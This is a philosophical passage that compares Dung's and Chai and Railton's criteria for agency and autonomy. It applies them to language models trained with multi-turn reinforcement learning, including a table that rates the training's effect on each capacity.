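Dung thinks that an agent must be at least minimally goal-directed. A robot that moved entirely at random might need no help to move or to affect things, but it would have no agency. Dung also says that one system has more agency overall than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, multi-turn training increases a model's agency if it improves planning and doesn't lower the other scores. Those scores could fall, because a model whose reasoning has collapsed into stock phrases may respond less well to disturbances.

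Chai and Railton list seven capacities in a working paper updated in July 2026. They would call even a sponge larva or a robotic vacuum cleaner an agent, as long as we keep in mind how few of the capacities it has. To assess the effects of training, we again apply the list.

| Chai and Railton's capacity | Effect of multi-turn training |
|---|---|
| Representing the environment, oneself and one's options | Small, since pretraining supplies most of this and GRPO alone hardly improves predictions of the environment |
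| Having goals and directing resources at them | Raises the pursuit of a given goal, but doesn't normally add new final goals |
| Assigning expected values to options | Unclear, because training may estimate these values without the model using them to choose |
| Choosing and starting behaviour | Raises it where the choices lead to reward |
| Planning and monitoring oneself | Raises it, especially recovery from errors |
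| Learning when results differ from expectations | Changes the weights during training, but leaves a frozen policy to adjust only through its context or notes |
| Using these capacities without outside control | Raises how much the model can do without help, but not who starts it or sets the task |

The score for learning could change after training. Chai and Railton mention recent methods that let a system adapt while it works on a new task. A system that updated its own weights during a repair would learn in a way a frozen policy can't.

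For Dung, a system that waits for a prompt lacks even minimal autonomy. Chai and Railton instead ask how independently a system exercises its other capacities, so a model that completes a long repair without help counts as more autonomous than one that needs advice at every step, even if a scheduler started both. Dung's test also depends on what counts as a prompt. Dung says that computer-controlled video game characters act without prompting, which is true only if starting the game doesn't count as a prompt.

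Dung treats efficacy as a separate dimension, but Chai and Railton do not. Connecting a model to a sandbox raises its efficacy immediately, whatever its training, so Dung's account makes it easier to separate the effects of training from those of equipment. Chai and Railton's list gives more detail about the abilities that training might improve. Neither account requires a system to maintain itself, so a model could score highly on most of these capacities and Barandiaran and Almendros would still deny that it is an agent.
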